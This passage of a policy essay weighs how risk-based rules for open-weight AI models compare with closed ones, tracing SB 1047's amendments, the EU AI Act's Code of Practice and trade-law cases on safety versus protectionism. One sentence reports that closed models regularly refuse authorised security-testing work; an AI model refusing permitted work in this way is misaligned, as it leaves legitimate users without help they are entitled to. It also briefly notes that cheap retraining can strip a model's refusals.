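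In the earlier example, with a limit of 2, an open-weight model could have a starting risk of at most 2.5, and a closed model could have one of up to 20. Suppose the best open-weight model now has a starting risk of 1.5, the best closed model is six months ahead at 2.1, and both figures double every year. The open-weight developer would reach its ceiling in about nine months, and the closed developer in a little over three years. For the more than two years in between, the rule would in effect forbid the best open-weight models while permitting the best closed ones.

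This calculation assumes that only the models' capabilities improve. A developer could also filter dangerous material out of the training data. If this cut the capable open-weight model's starting risk from 10 to 2.4, its residual risk would be 2.4 × 0.8 = 1.92, and it would pass. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make open weights safer. Defences outside the model can improve too. The second half of Anthropic's framework proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying to secure widely used open-source software, and funding national agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws. If such measures removed three-quarters of the harm the capable open-weight model could do, its residual risk would fall from 8 to 2, and it would just pass. Governments that want to keep open weights legal therefore have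 a strong reason to pay for these defences.

The critics also tend to assume that the limit would be low. Lambert predicted on 12 July that the US would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully more capable than GLM-5.2, and that the first such model would arrive within six months. Z.ai released the stronger GLM-5.3 soon afterwards, and the White House's August framework left open models out. A model can also be very good at hacking without posing a significant risk of catastrophe. GLM-5.3 helped researchers to attack Firefox, but that is far less severe than a single incident that causes 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The model might pass a test under either definition, but no one can know without running one.

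A developer whose model failed the test might still be able to sell it by keeping the weights private and offering access online with safeguards. Some companies could tolerate this, but it would be worse for Chinese developers, who publish weights partly because they lack the chips to serve every user themselves, as Scientific American's analyst explains. American export controls, which Anthropic wants to keep, helped cause that shortage. One policy Anthropic supports could therefore push a Chinese developer towards open weights, while another stops it from publishing them.

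Some users would lose too. Mishcon de Reya says that closed models regularly refuse to help with authorised security testing, and that running an open-weight model locally is currently the only reliable way to do some of this work. A simple risk limit doesn't take such losses into account. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers for the largest developers it covers would instead assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the capable open-weight model had a residual risk of 8 and benefits worth 12 on the same scale, it would fail under a limit of 2 but pass under the Act. But benefits are very hard to measure, and a developer would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

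The Act's definition of risk could also raise or lower the ceiling. It excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). So a developer apparently couldn't defend a release by showing that an earlier open-weight model gives the same answers. This prevents developers from using each release to justify the next, but it could also block a model that adds almost no danger.

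Alexander himself prefers to wait. He expects the first serious crimes committed with open-weight models to be limited, and thinks governments will then act quickly. This seems plausible for hacking, though acting then would do nothing about the copies already in circulation. He admits that biology is riskier, because attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

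If safeguards on open weights remain easy to remove and the models become dangerous enough, a testing rule would therefore in effect ban open-weight models above some capability level. A closed model with the same residual risk would also fail, so the rule isn't aimed at rivals. Still, "we don't support a ban" is an incomplete answer. Alexander thinks people who back policies with side effects on open weights "should honestly admit the incidental damage". For Anthropic, that would mean estimating which open-weight models would fail and how soon.

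## How have lawmakers changed the burden on open-weight developers without dropping the safety aim?

The same worry about a dangerous model can lead to very different laws. Legislators may require a developer to keep control of every copy, to take reasonable care before publishing, or only to explain its precautions. Open-weight developers will find the first duty far harder than the last. California moved through most of this range in 2024 and 2025, and the European Union (EU) mixed these approaches in its AI Act. California's legislators wanted to prevent nearly the same disasters in each draft of their 2024 bill, so comparing the drafts shows how much of the burden came from the wording.

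### California's shutdown duty

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any open-weight model of the time had used. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, or mass casualties from a biological weapon.

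The April draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to be capable of a "full shutdown" before it began training a model. This meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which the bill defined to include any individual or company, not just the developer. Read literally, the draft would have required Meta to have a way to switch off a copy of its model on a stranger's computer, though the stranger could defeat any such switch by removing it or disconnecting the machine.

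The draft also made developers responsible for what other people did to their models. Before releasing a model, a developer had to adopt reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from causing a critical harm with it or a derivative, including any modified copy.

A developer could avoid both duties by making a "positive safety determination". This required the developer to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability, even after outside experts had modified it. The developer of a harmless model could therefore publish the weights, however large the model was. Critics who called the bill a ban on open models tended to leave out this exemption.

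The problem arose when a developer couldn't rule out a hazardous capability. Suppose a closed developer and an open-weight developer were both in that position, and their models had the same residual risk of 2, including the risk of something going wrong after release. The closed developer could satisfy the shutdown duty by building a switch into its own service, but the open-weight developer could satisfy it only by keeping the weights private. Because the risk was the same, it can't explain the difference in their burdens.

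Meta complained to Wiener in June about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. It also objected that the bill required developers to meet testing standards that didn't exist yet. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published that July, explained why the rule on modified copies worried the company. If Meta had to vouch for copies that other people had trained to stop refusing requests, its only safe option might be not to publish the model.

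Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and supported the bill, accepted this consequence. If the bill stopped such models, he told Understanding AI, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Understanding AI argued that this was reasonable for truly existential risks but not for more ordinary ones. For example, someone can turn a truck into a bomb, but if a law made truck manufacturers certify that nobody would do so, they might stop making trucks.

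### What the amendments changed

Legislators rewrote the provisions that troubled open-weight developers at least twice before they passed the bill in late August.

| | April 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must be able to shut down | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | The model, and any derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
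| When someone who retrains the model becomes responsible for it | No set point | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations, if they cost over $10 million |
| What the developer's safety plan must provide | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) thought the June wording had already settled the shutdown question. It assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that had invested in open-source developers, disagreed, pointing out that the words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to the original model. It also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, which would make the model less safe.

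The firm's reading was doubtful at best. The June draft counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy would have fallen outside the duty unless the developer still controlled it. But a company deciding whether to publish a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars might not want to rely on that argument in court. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), removed the doubt by applying the phrase "controlled by a developer" to the original model as well. Closed developers still had to be able to shut their models down, and open-weight developers had to be able to do so until they published theirs.

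Responsibility for modified copies was harder to settle. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Wiener had promised that open-source developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially retrained. The June draft set the threshold for substantial retraining at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible.

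The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after retraining on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training data. Almost anyone could strip out a model's refusals, and its developer would still be responsible.

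The $10 million threshold did little to fix this, because it mainly protected people who modify models, such as start-ups, and at first it did not help even them. According to Understanding AI, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2024, so the 3 × 10²⁵ operations needed to cross the compute threshold cost about $30 million. Anyone who did that much retraining had already crossed the $10 million threshold, which would have begun to matter only after computing prices had fallen by two-thirds.

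The amendment also left a gap, because the final text counted a retrained copy as a derivative only if the retraining cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the cheap retraining that people worried about. Open-weight developers still had to consider such retraining, because their safety plans had to assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The bill also forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "materially enabling" a critical harm.

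The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably helped open-weight developers more. A developer will struggle to give an assurance about strangers' conduct if it can't predict what they will do, but it can argue that it took care by describing its tests, the dangerous material it removed from the training data and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. The final text made that comparison relevant in court, though not decisive.

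### Who changed their minds?

In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It objected mainly that a new state agency would issue detailed guidance and that the state could punish developers before any harm had occurred if they departed from that guidance. Legislators abolished the proposed agency and narrowed the state's powers. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It expected the burden to fall on itself and other large laboratories and largely spare smaller companies.

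Anthropic's remaining complaints in that letter were about audits, injunctions, deadlines for reporting incidents and checks on cloud computing customers, not open weights. Its support therefore seems to have been a response to the changes in enforcement, and it is weak evidence about whether the company wanted to hold back open-weight rivals.

Open-source groups were harder to satisfy. On 8 August, before the last amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that the bill would make developers certify outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify", especially for derivative models. They compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. Mozilla added in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would further concentrate AI in a few large companies and make it less safe.

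The amendments didn't win over the main opponents. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* acknowledged that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but still objected that it regulated the development of models and not their misuse. The AI Alliance, which Meta had launched with IBM, also favoured a veto. Their continued opposition suggests that the shutdown duty was never their only concern. They objected to holding a developer responsible for what others do with its model, which the final bill still did to some extent.

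Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the law firm Foley & Lardner reports that he highlighted concerns about which models it covered. California enacted SB 53 in 2025. It puts much less pressure on open-weight developers because it requires companies to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained, prescribes no particular standard.

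### Europe's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act requires less documentation from open developers. A company that offers a general-purpose model, one that people can use for many tasks, normally has to document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it. Models under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt from these duties, though some copyright obligations remain. The exemption is sensible because outsiders can inspect a published model themselves and so need less documentation from the developer.

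The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm. The Act presumes that a model could pose such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Training the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵. A new open-weight model trained with that many operations would have fallen well below SB 1047's threshold but would lose the European exemption unless its developer could rebut the presumption.

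Developers of models with systemic risk, whether open or closed, have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. According to Latham & Watkins, a company that modifies someone else's model may also take on duties, but only for its modifications. This divides responsibility more clearly than SB 1047 did, although the original developer still has to consider what others could do with its model.

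### Security until publication

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The sixth commitment in the safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires each developer to name the kinds of attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders and its own staff, and to adopt protections good enough to stop them. The developer also has to describe how far these protections match recognised guidance, such as RAND's report on securing model weights.

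The commitment requires a developer to protect a model only "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". It also exempts models whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can already download. A model that equals the best open-weight model doesn't qualify for this exemption.

Both limits follow from marginal risk, since a thief gains little from stealing a model if the same one or a better one is free. The security burden falls mostly on the leading closed developers, whose models are more capable than anything public. Closed developers further behind can qualify for the exemption when other companies publish models at least as capable as theirs. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, as UK AISI estimated for hacking, a leading closed model could qualify about half a year after its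 release, though its developer would usually have a stronger model to protect by then.

The commitment doesn't explain how to decide whether a closed model is "inferior" if it is worse than GLM-5.3 at hacking but better at designing viruses. Elsewhere, Samwald and colleagues ask developers to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. On that reading, a developer shouldn't claim the exemption for a model that is better at something dangerous.

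SB 1047 excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, but information from other models large enough to fall under the bill didn't count as available elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exclusion. Under these American rules, one dangerous open-weight release wouldn't excuse the next, whereas under the EU's security commitment, one release can end the duty to guard many weaker models. The difference is defensible because the European exemption lifts only the duty to protect models from theft, and a developer that wants to publish a model still has to justify the release.

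That justification prevents open-weight developers from avoiding the rest of the Code by publishing their weights. A developer can put a model on the market only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people bypassing or disabling the safeguards. The safeguards must also be robust enough against jailbreaks and malicious retraining, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". An open-weight developer may therefore need to do more before release than a closed developer with an equally capable model.

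An open-weight developer has some choice about how to reduce the risk. Samwald and colleagues list filtering the training data, giving others tools to reduce the risk, and limiting access at first before publishing the weights. Openness also makes one duty easier to meet. Developers normally have to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and they can do this by publishing the weights.

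The Code's weakness is that each developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The developer must define measurable levels of danger and explain to the EU's AI Office why its criteria are good enough, but two developers could set different limits for the same danger. An open-weight developer could set a generous limit to permit a release, and a closed developer could do the same to avoid delaying a product. Equal treatment therefore depends on the AI Office noticing these differences.

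### Who signed the Code?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

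Openness alone doesn't explain who signed. Mistral and Meta had both published weights before, but they made opposite choices. xAI accepted only the chapter with the most difficult requirements for open-weight models. Kaplan's public objection didn't single out open weights. The leading closed developers agreed to a security duty that falls mainly on them, but their signatures aren't strong evidence of sincerity, because they already had security programmes and would have had to comply with the Act anyway.

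A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must still comply with the law, but it can show that it complies in some other way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The choice has mattered more since 2 August 2026, the date set for the Commission's enforcement powers to begin. These powers include demanding information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls, though a recall can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

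### Duties of control and duties of outcome

California's first shutdown duty required developers to be able to stop every copy of a model. A developer that has published the weights cannot do that, no matter how dangerous the model is. The EU's rule on acceptable risk instead requires developers to keep the expected harm below some level. Publishing the weights makes this harder, by an amount that depends on the model.

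Suppose an open-weight model has a residual risk of 6 and the law allows at most 2. Its developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, publish a smaller version, or delay releasing the weights until defenders have fixed the weaknesses the model can exploit. If these measures bring the risk down to 2, the developer complies. Under a duty to control every copy, they would not help, because they would not make the developer any more able to shut the model down.

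A legislator who wants to reduce harm without discouraging openness for its own sake should therefore usually prefer a duty of outcome. Anthropic recommended a similar approach to Newsom for a different reason, arguing that AI companies were better placed than most to judge which precautions work, so "incentivizing the right outcome seems more promising than prescribing rules".

This advice has limits, as the open-source letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face shows. They objected to a duty of outcome, because nobody can honestly certify what every user of a published model will do. A duty of outcome can be as impossible to meet as a duty of control if it makes the developer guarantee other people's conduct. It works better if it concerns something the developer can measure before release, such as how much a skilled person can get the model to do after a fixed amount of retraining.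 Even then, the tests have to be good enough, and in August 2024 members of Congress warned in a letter on the House Science Committee Democrats' website that the standards and evaluations needed to implement SB 1047 were "significantly underdeveloped".

Defenders of stricter rules can turn this objection around. If tests are unreliable, a developer may publish a model that passes and turns out to be catastrophic, and only control would let anyone correct the mistake. Requiring control is worthwhile if

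p × H > B

where p is the chance that the tests wrongly clear a dangerous model, H is the harm that a shutdown could have prevented, and B is the benefit lost by not publishing. Suppose H is 500 units and B is 6. With a 2% chance of error, the expected harm is 10 units, so control is worth its cost. With a 1% chance it is 5 units, and the developer should publish.

For some dangers, control may be the only measure that works. If a model were dangerous in a way that its developer couldn't filter out and defenders couldn't match in time, no open-weight release would keep the harm below a sensible limit. The duty of outcome would then rule out open release, as a duty of control does, but it would do so because of evidence about that model.

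People also disagree about how much evidence legislators should demand before they regulate. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, opposed SB 1047 in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She saw no "clear benefit for the public" and preferred to monitor open models in case risks emerged. That preference was easier to defend in 2024 than after GLM-5.3, although the evidence since then is mainly about hacking.

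The April draft of SB 1047 was closer to requiring a safe outcome than its critics acknowledged, because a developer that could show its model was harmless didn't need a shutdown switch. If the evidence was unclear, the developer had to keep the ability to shut the model down. Under the final text, the Attorney General would have had to show in court that a developer had failed to take reasonable care or had released a model with an unreasonable risk. The draft put the burden of uncertainty about the risk on open-weight developers, while the final text left more of it with the public.

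## How do courts and trade tribunals tell a safety rule from protection?

For decades, judges have heard disputes over safety or consumer rules that fell mainly on companies from another country or state. Those companies usually argue that the burden shows the rule's real purpose is protection. Judges have mostly refused to accept this without more evidence, and their reasons provide tests that others can apply to a rule without knowing what its supporters wanted.

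The cases come from two bodies of law, that of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and US constitutional law. WTO members have agreed not to treat imports less favourably than "like" domestic products. A panel hears each dispute first, and in the cases below the losing side could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body. The US Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and the Supreme Court has inferred from it that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states.

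### Asbestos and clove cigarettes

France banned asbestos from January 1997, with temporary exceptions where no safer substitute was available. Canada, which exported a type called chrysotile, challenged the ban. French manufacturers could make some of the same products with fibres of PVA (a plastic), cellulose or glass, and Canada argued that France had to treat chrysotile no less favourably than these substitutes.

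The WTO panel found that asbestos and its substitute fibres were alike because they could replace each other in some uses, and it declined to consider the danger of asbestos at that stage. It upheld the ban on asbestos only under an exception for measures necessary to protect health. The WTO's Appellate Body reversed the finding that the fibres were alike in *European Communities* (2001), which trade lawyers call EC–Asbestos. Inhaled chrysotile, a form of asbestos, causes cancers that kill almost everyone who develops them, and the judges couldn't see how a comparison of physical properties could leave that out.

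In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body treated likeness as a question about competition, which depends on the products' physical properties, their uses, what buyers want and how customs officials classify them. Danger matters because it is a physical property and because it probably puts buyers off. Canada had offered no evidence about buyers' preferences, so it had failed to prove that asbestos and the substitute fibres were alike. This ruling is narrower than the common summary, that a dangerous product is not "like" a safe one. Only one of the three judges would have declared the fibres unlike on the medical evidence alone.

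The majority's approach works less well if the people who choose a product don't suffer the harm. Someone who might inhale asbestos has a reason to avoid it, but a power company may regard clean coal and dirty coal as close substitutes, because other people breathe the smoke. The two coals would then probably count as "like" despite the difference in risk, and a tribunal would have to consider the risk at a later stage.

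The Appellate Body also upheld the panel's finding that the ban was necessary, which depended on whether a less burdensome rule would have worked. Canada proposed "controlled use", meaning working practices that limit exposure to the fibres. The panel had doubted that these practices would protect builders and people doing their own home repairs, and had found that they could leave a significant risk of disease even where workers followed them more reliably. Because France had decided to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, it did not have to accept an alternative that would let some of the disease continue.

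Other parts of the ruling gave regulators considerable freedom. They don't have to quantify a risk, and they may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. They may also ban a very dangerous product while permitting a substitute that is less dangerous but not harmless. France hardly needed this freedom, since international bodies had recognised chrysotile as a carcinogen since 1977 and all four of the panel's experts agreed that it endangered health.

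The United States lost a similar case in 2012. In 2009, Congress had banned cigarettes with a distinctive flavour, such as fruit, candy or clove, because flavours mask the harshness of tobacco and make it easier for young people to start smoking. It exempted menthol. According to ASIL's *Cigarettes and Public Health at the WTO*, clove cigarettes made up 0.1% of the American market and came overwhelmingly from Indonesia. Menthol cigarettes made up about 26%, and American companies made most of them.

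The panel that first heard Indonesia's complaint used something close to the cost-incidence test. It observed that the ban imposed costs on foreign producers, notably in Indonesia, but not on any American entity. The WTO's Appellate Body also found discrimination, but it criticised the panel for not explaining this point about costs clearly, and it denied that a burden on imports is enough to prove discrimination. It wrote that a tribunal must also ask whether the burden "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction" and whether the rule is even-handed. It added that a government may try to keep the costs of its regulations down, provided that it doesn't discriminate.

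The American ban on clove cigarettes failed because menthol masks the harshness of tobacco just as cloves do, and that effect was the law's reason for banning cloves. The ban was under-inclusive, in the sense used above for AI rules, and American companies benefited most from the gap.

The US government said it exempted menthol because a ban might overwhelm the health system with millions of smokers in withdrawal and might create a black market. The Appellate Body replied that smokers are addicted to nicotine, not to menthol, and could still buy ordinary cigarettes. This answers the withdrawal argument well but the black market argument less well, because people who prefer menthol might buy it illegally even with ordinary cigarettes on sale. The judges held only that it wasn't clear the risks would materialise. They evidently expected a government to have better evidence when an exemption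 so closely follows the line between domestic and foreign producers.

The US also pointed out that the law banned flavoured cigarettes that domestic companies had made before 2009. But it acknowledged that these had been on sale only briefly and had a small market share, and the Appellate Body doubted that including them would have changed the result. Pointing to a few burdened insiders is therefore a poor defence if the rule leaves nearly all of the insiders' business alone.

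The Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* explains that the panel also rejected Indonesia's claim that the ban restricted trade more than necessary. Indonesia had not shown that the ban would do nothing to reduce youth smoking, or that a less restrictive measure would reduce it as much. A rule can therefore serve a real safety purpose, have no proven alternative and still discriminate. Congress could have removed the discrimination by banning menthol as well, which would have left clove producers as badly off as before. The two governments settled in 2014, with clove cigarettes still banned and menthol cigarettes still on sale.

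### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

The clove ban was one clause in a long statute that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Philip Morris USA, which makes Marlboro and was the country's largest cigarette company, supported the statute, while its main competitors, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed it. Opponents nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because new limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the market leader. This looks like a textbook attempt to raise rivals' costs, and Philip Morris would do badly on the cost-incidence test.

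Indonesia argued that the menthol exemption was a political compromise with the American tobacco industry. The Appellate Body based its finding of discrimination on the law's design and the market figures, without deciding what Philip Morris wanted.

A search for Philip Morris's advantage might even have led to the wrong clause. Reynolds's Kool and Salem and Lorillard's Newport dominated the American menthol market, according to the figures the WTO cited, while Philip Morris's Marlboro had a smaller share. The menthol exemption protected American companies from Indonesian ones, but it helped Reynolds and Lorillard, which opposed the statute, at least as much as it helped Philip Morris, the statute's most prominent supporter. Philip Morris may well have wanted the exemption too, but the advertising clause, which wasn't part of Indonesia's case, most plausibly helped it against its domestic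 rivals.

Many public health groups, the counterparts of the Baptists in Yandle's story, also backed the statute. A critic who judged the whole law by its supporters would have either rejected the parts those groups wanted because of Philip Morris or missed the menthol exemption because of the groups' support.

### Tuna and the idea of calibration

Asbestos was far more dangerous than its substitutes, and menthol and clove cigarettes shared the feature that concerned Congress. But in many disputes, including the long one over the American "dolphin-safe" label for tinned tuna, several activities carry the same kind of risk to different degrees.

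In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Some crews find the tuna by chasing the dolphins and setting nets around them, which can injure or drown the dolphins. Mexico's fleet relied on this method, while American boats mostly fished elsewhere by other means. The US did not let sellers use the "dolphin-safe" label for tuna caught this way. Outside the eastern tropical Pacific, according to Crowley and Howse in *Tuna–Dolphin II*, it accepted a captain's declaration that the crew had set no nets on dolphins and killed none. Mexico produced some credible evidence that fishing was harming dolphins there too.

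The Appellate Body ruled against the US in 2012. It accepted that Mexico's fishing method was especially dangerous to dolphins and that the US could treat it strictly. But it found that the label rules did too little about the dangers from other fishing methods in other waters, so they were not "calibrated" to the risks.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one fishing method harms ten dolphins for every 1,000 nets, a second harms four and a third harms none. Under a rule, the first method can't get a dolphin-safe label, while the other two need only the captain's word. The rule is correctly strictest on the most dangerous method, but it treats the second as if it were as safe as the third. The fleet using the first method has a valid complaint about this, even though it deserves the strictest treatment.

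The US responded by tightening its requirements for other fisheries in 2013, but the Appellate Body found the changes insufficient in 2015. The US tightened the requirements again in 2016 and also required training for captains. In December 2018, in the WTO's *United States* (2018), the Appellate Body accepted the new rules. Tuna caught by setting nets on dolphins still couldn't carry the label, so the burden on that method was much the same under the lawful rules as under the unlawful ones. The difference was in how much the US required of other fisheries, which no one could have seen by looking only at the burden on Mexico.

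Calibration is hard because it requires information about everyone who might carry the risk, including those nobody has accused. WTO judges wrote in 2018 that a tribunal has to examine the risks to dolphins from different fishing methods in all the relevant ocean areas where crews use them. A regulator that collects detailed data only on the fleet it already suspects can't honestly pass this test, because it doesn't know how dangerous the other fleets are.

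The two governments also disagreed about how to measure risk. The panels measured the risk of each fishing method by the dolphin deaths and injuries it caused, including unobserved ones. Mexico also wanted to compare how reliably each fishery certified and tracked its tuna, according to a submission defending the panels by USTR, the US government's trade office. Mexico lost the appeal, but its argument was reasonable, because a fleet with few recorded deaths and poor records would look safe on the panels' measure and doubtful on Mexico's. Whoever chooses the measure can therefore decide which rules look calibrated to risk.

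### Petrol stations, milk jugs and apples

American courts have let states impose some very uneven burdens. During the 1973 oil shortage, a survey by Maryland officials indicated that oil companies had favoured the petrol stations they ran themselves. The state then banned companies that produce or refine oil from running stations there. No one produced or refined oil in Maryland, so the ban fell entirely on out-of-state companies. Exxon had to give up 36 stations, and three other refiners, which sold petrol cheaply and only through their own stations, said they might leave the state.

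In Exxon v. Maryland (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. The justices compared Maryland's local dealers with out-of-state competitors that ran stations but didn't refine oil, and the law treated both groups the same. Companies bore the burden because they refined oil, not because they came from another state. The Court's comparison resembles the earlier one between developers of equal risk.

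Open Casebook's *Module 4* notes that Harry Blackmun, the only justice to dissent on this point, thought Exxon was the same as Hunt, an earlier case in which the Court had struck down a state law. His objection has some force, because if no local company refines oil, a legislator who wants to protect local dealers from their strongest outside competitors can write a law about refiners without mentioning where they come from. The majority showed that the law spared some outside companies, but that doesn't quite show that it didn't protect local ones. Maryland's best defence was its survey, which gave it a reason unrelated to location for regulating refiners.

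Three years later, the Court again deferred to a state. Minnesota had banned the sale of milk in plastic containers that customers couldn't return or refill, but allowed disposable paperboard cartons. The legislature wanted to save energy and resources and reduce waste. Minnesota had an industry producing pulpwood, the raw material for paperboard, while much of the plastics industry was elsewhere. After hearing extensive evidence, a trial judge found that the law's "actual basis" was to help parts of the local dairy and pulpwood industries at the expense of their competitors.

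The U.S. Supreme Court ended the dispute in *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery Co* (1981) by upholding the ban. The justices did not accept the trial judge's view of its purpose, because Minnesota's supreme court had reached the opposite conclusion and the legislative history supported that conclusion. They also declined to strike down the law merely because some legislators had sought votes by mentioning its benefits to local industry.

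The challengers had brought impressive evidence that the ban would lead customers to switch to cartons that did more environmental damage. This wasn't enough to show that the distinction between plastic and paperboard was irrational, because the state only had to show that the question was "at least debatable". On the Commerce Clause claim, the justices noted that the ban applied to every milk retailer, wherever the milk, the container or the seller came from. The plastics industry outside the state would bear more of the burden than Minnesota's pulpwood industry, but the difference was not "clearly excessive" compared with the likely benefits.

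Half of the eight challengers were Minnesota businesses, including a maker of plastic milk jugs. This is useful evidence against the theory that the law targeted out-of-state businesses. It is better evidence than the American fruit-flavoured cigarettes provided in the clove case, because these companies were active enough in the market to sue. It is weaker evidence against the trial judge's theory that the law favoured some local companies over others.

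The milk and clove laws each banned a product and exempted an established one with much the same fault. Minnesota's legislators argued that it was easier to stop plastic jugs before investors had put money into them than to remove cartons that shops already sold. Supporters of the menthol exemption could make a similar argument about a product that millions of people used. The argument succeeded at the Supreme Court but failed at the WTO, partly because the Court was willing to let a legislature deal with a problem one step at a time. The WTO's judges required a justification for treating the two products differently. Yandle's advice to examine exemptions for existing producers closely is nearer to the WTO's approach.

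In Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission (1977), the US Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that required closed containers of apples sold in the state to display either the federal quality grade or no grade at all. The law applied to all sellers, and the state said it wanted to protect consumers from confusing labels. But Washington State, the country's largest apple producer, had its own inspection system, with grades that equalled or exceeded the federal ones. Its growers had to remove those grades or pack apples for North Carolina separately. North Carolina had no grading system of its own, so its growers lost nothing.

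The Supreme Court found that North Carolina's law raised costs for Washington's growers and took away an advantage they had earned. It also did little for consumers. Sellers could comply by giving no information about quality, which would not clear up confusion, and shoppers seldom saw the containers because shops took the apples out to display them. The state could have required the federal grade while allowing growers to print their own beside it. Once a court finds discrimination, the state has to show both that the law brings local benefits and that no non-discriminatory alternative would protect them adequately, and North Carolina could show neither.

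The justices had evidence about motive in this case, a written statement by the state's agriculture commissioner that local apple producers were mainly responsible for the law. The Court mentioned it but said it didn't need to decide whether the legislature had meant to protect those producers, because the law's effects and its poor fit with its stated purpose were enough to settle the case.

In Exxon, the justices distinguished Hunt because North Carolina had raised outsiders' costs and favoured local dealers in other ways, while Maryland treated local and out-of-state dealers alike. The cases also differed in how well the burden matched the problem. Maryland had evidence that refiners were causing the trouble it wanted to stop. In Hunt, nobody had shown that Washington's grades misled anyone, and the apple law burdened the companies with the better inspection system.

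### Five tests

The cases yield five tests, each of which can mislead if used alone:

| Test | What to ask | Main cases | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Which products are comparable once their dangers count? | EC–Asbestos | Buyers may not care about harm to other people |
| Equal treatment | Do insiders and outsiders who pose the same risk bear the same burden? | Exxon | Perhaps only outsiders have the regulated feature |
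| Calibration | Does the rule get stricter as the risk rises, for everyone? | US–Tuna II | The result depends on which harms count |
| Gaps | Does an exemption cover the same danger, and do insiders benefit? | US–Clove Cigarettes, Hunt | A legislature may be dealing with a problem in stages |
| Alternatives | Would a less burdensome rule protect people as well? | EC–Asbestos, Hunt | A target of zero risk leaves little except a ban |

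A tribunal has to decide who is alike before it can judge whether a rule treats them equally. In WTO law, likeness depends mainly on competition. In the clove case, the Appellate Body rejected the panel's view that the challenged law's health purpose should shape the whole question of likeness. For judging whether a rule follows a risk, it makes more sense to compare those who pose the same danger, whether or not they compete for the same customers. Competitors who pose no danger belong in the comparison only to check that the rule leaves them alone.

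The test for gaps is usually the easiest to apply because exemptions are visible in the text. Anyone reading the 2009 tobacco law could see that it exempted menthol and ask about menthol's effects. Calibration needs much more data, but it can reveal a problem the other comparisons would miss, as it did with the fishing methods that the label rules hardly addressed.

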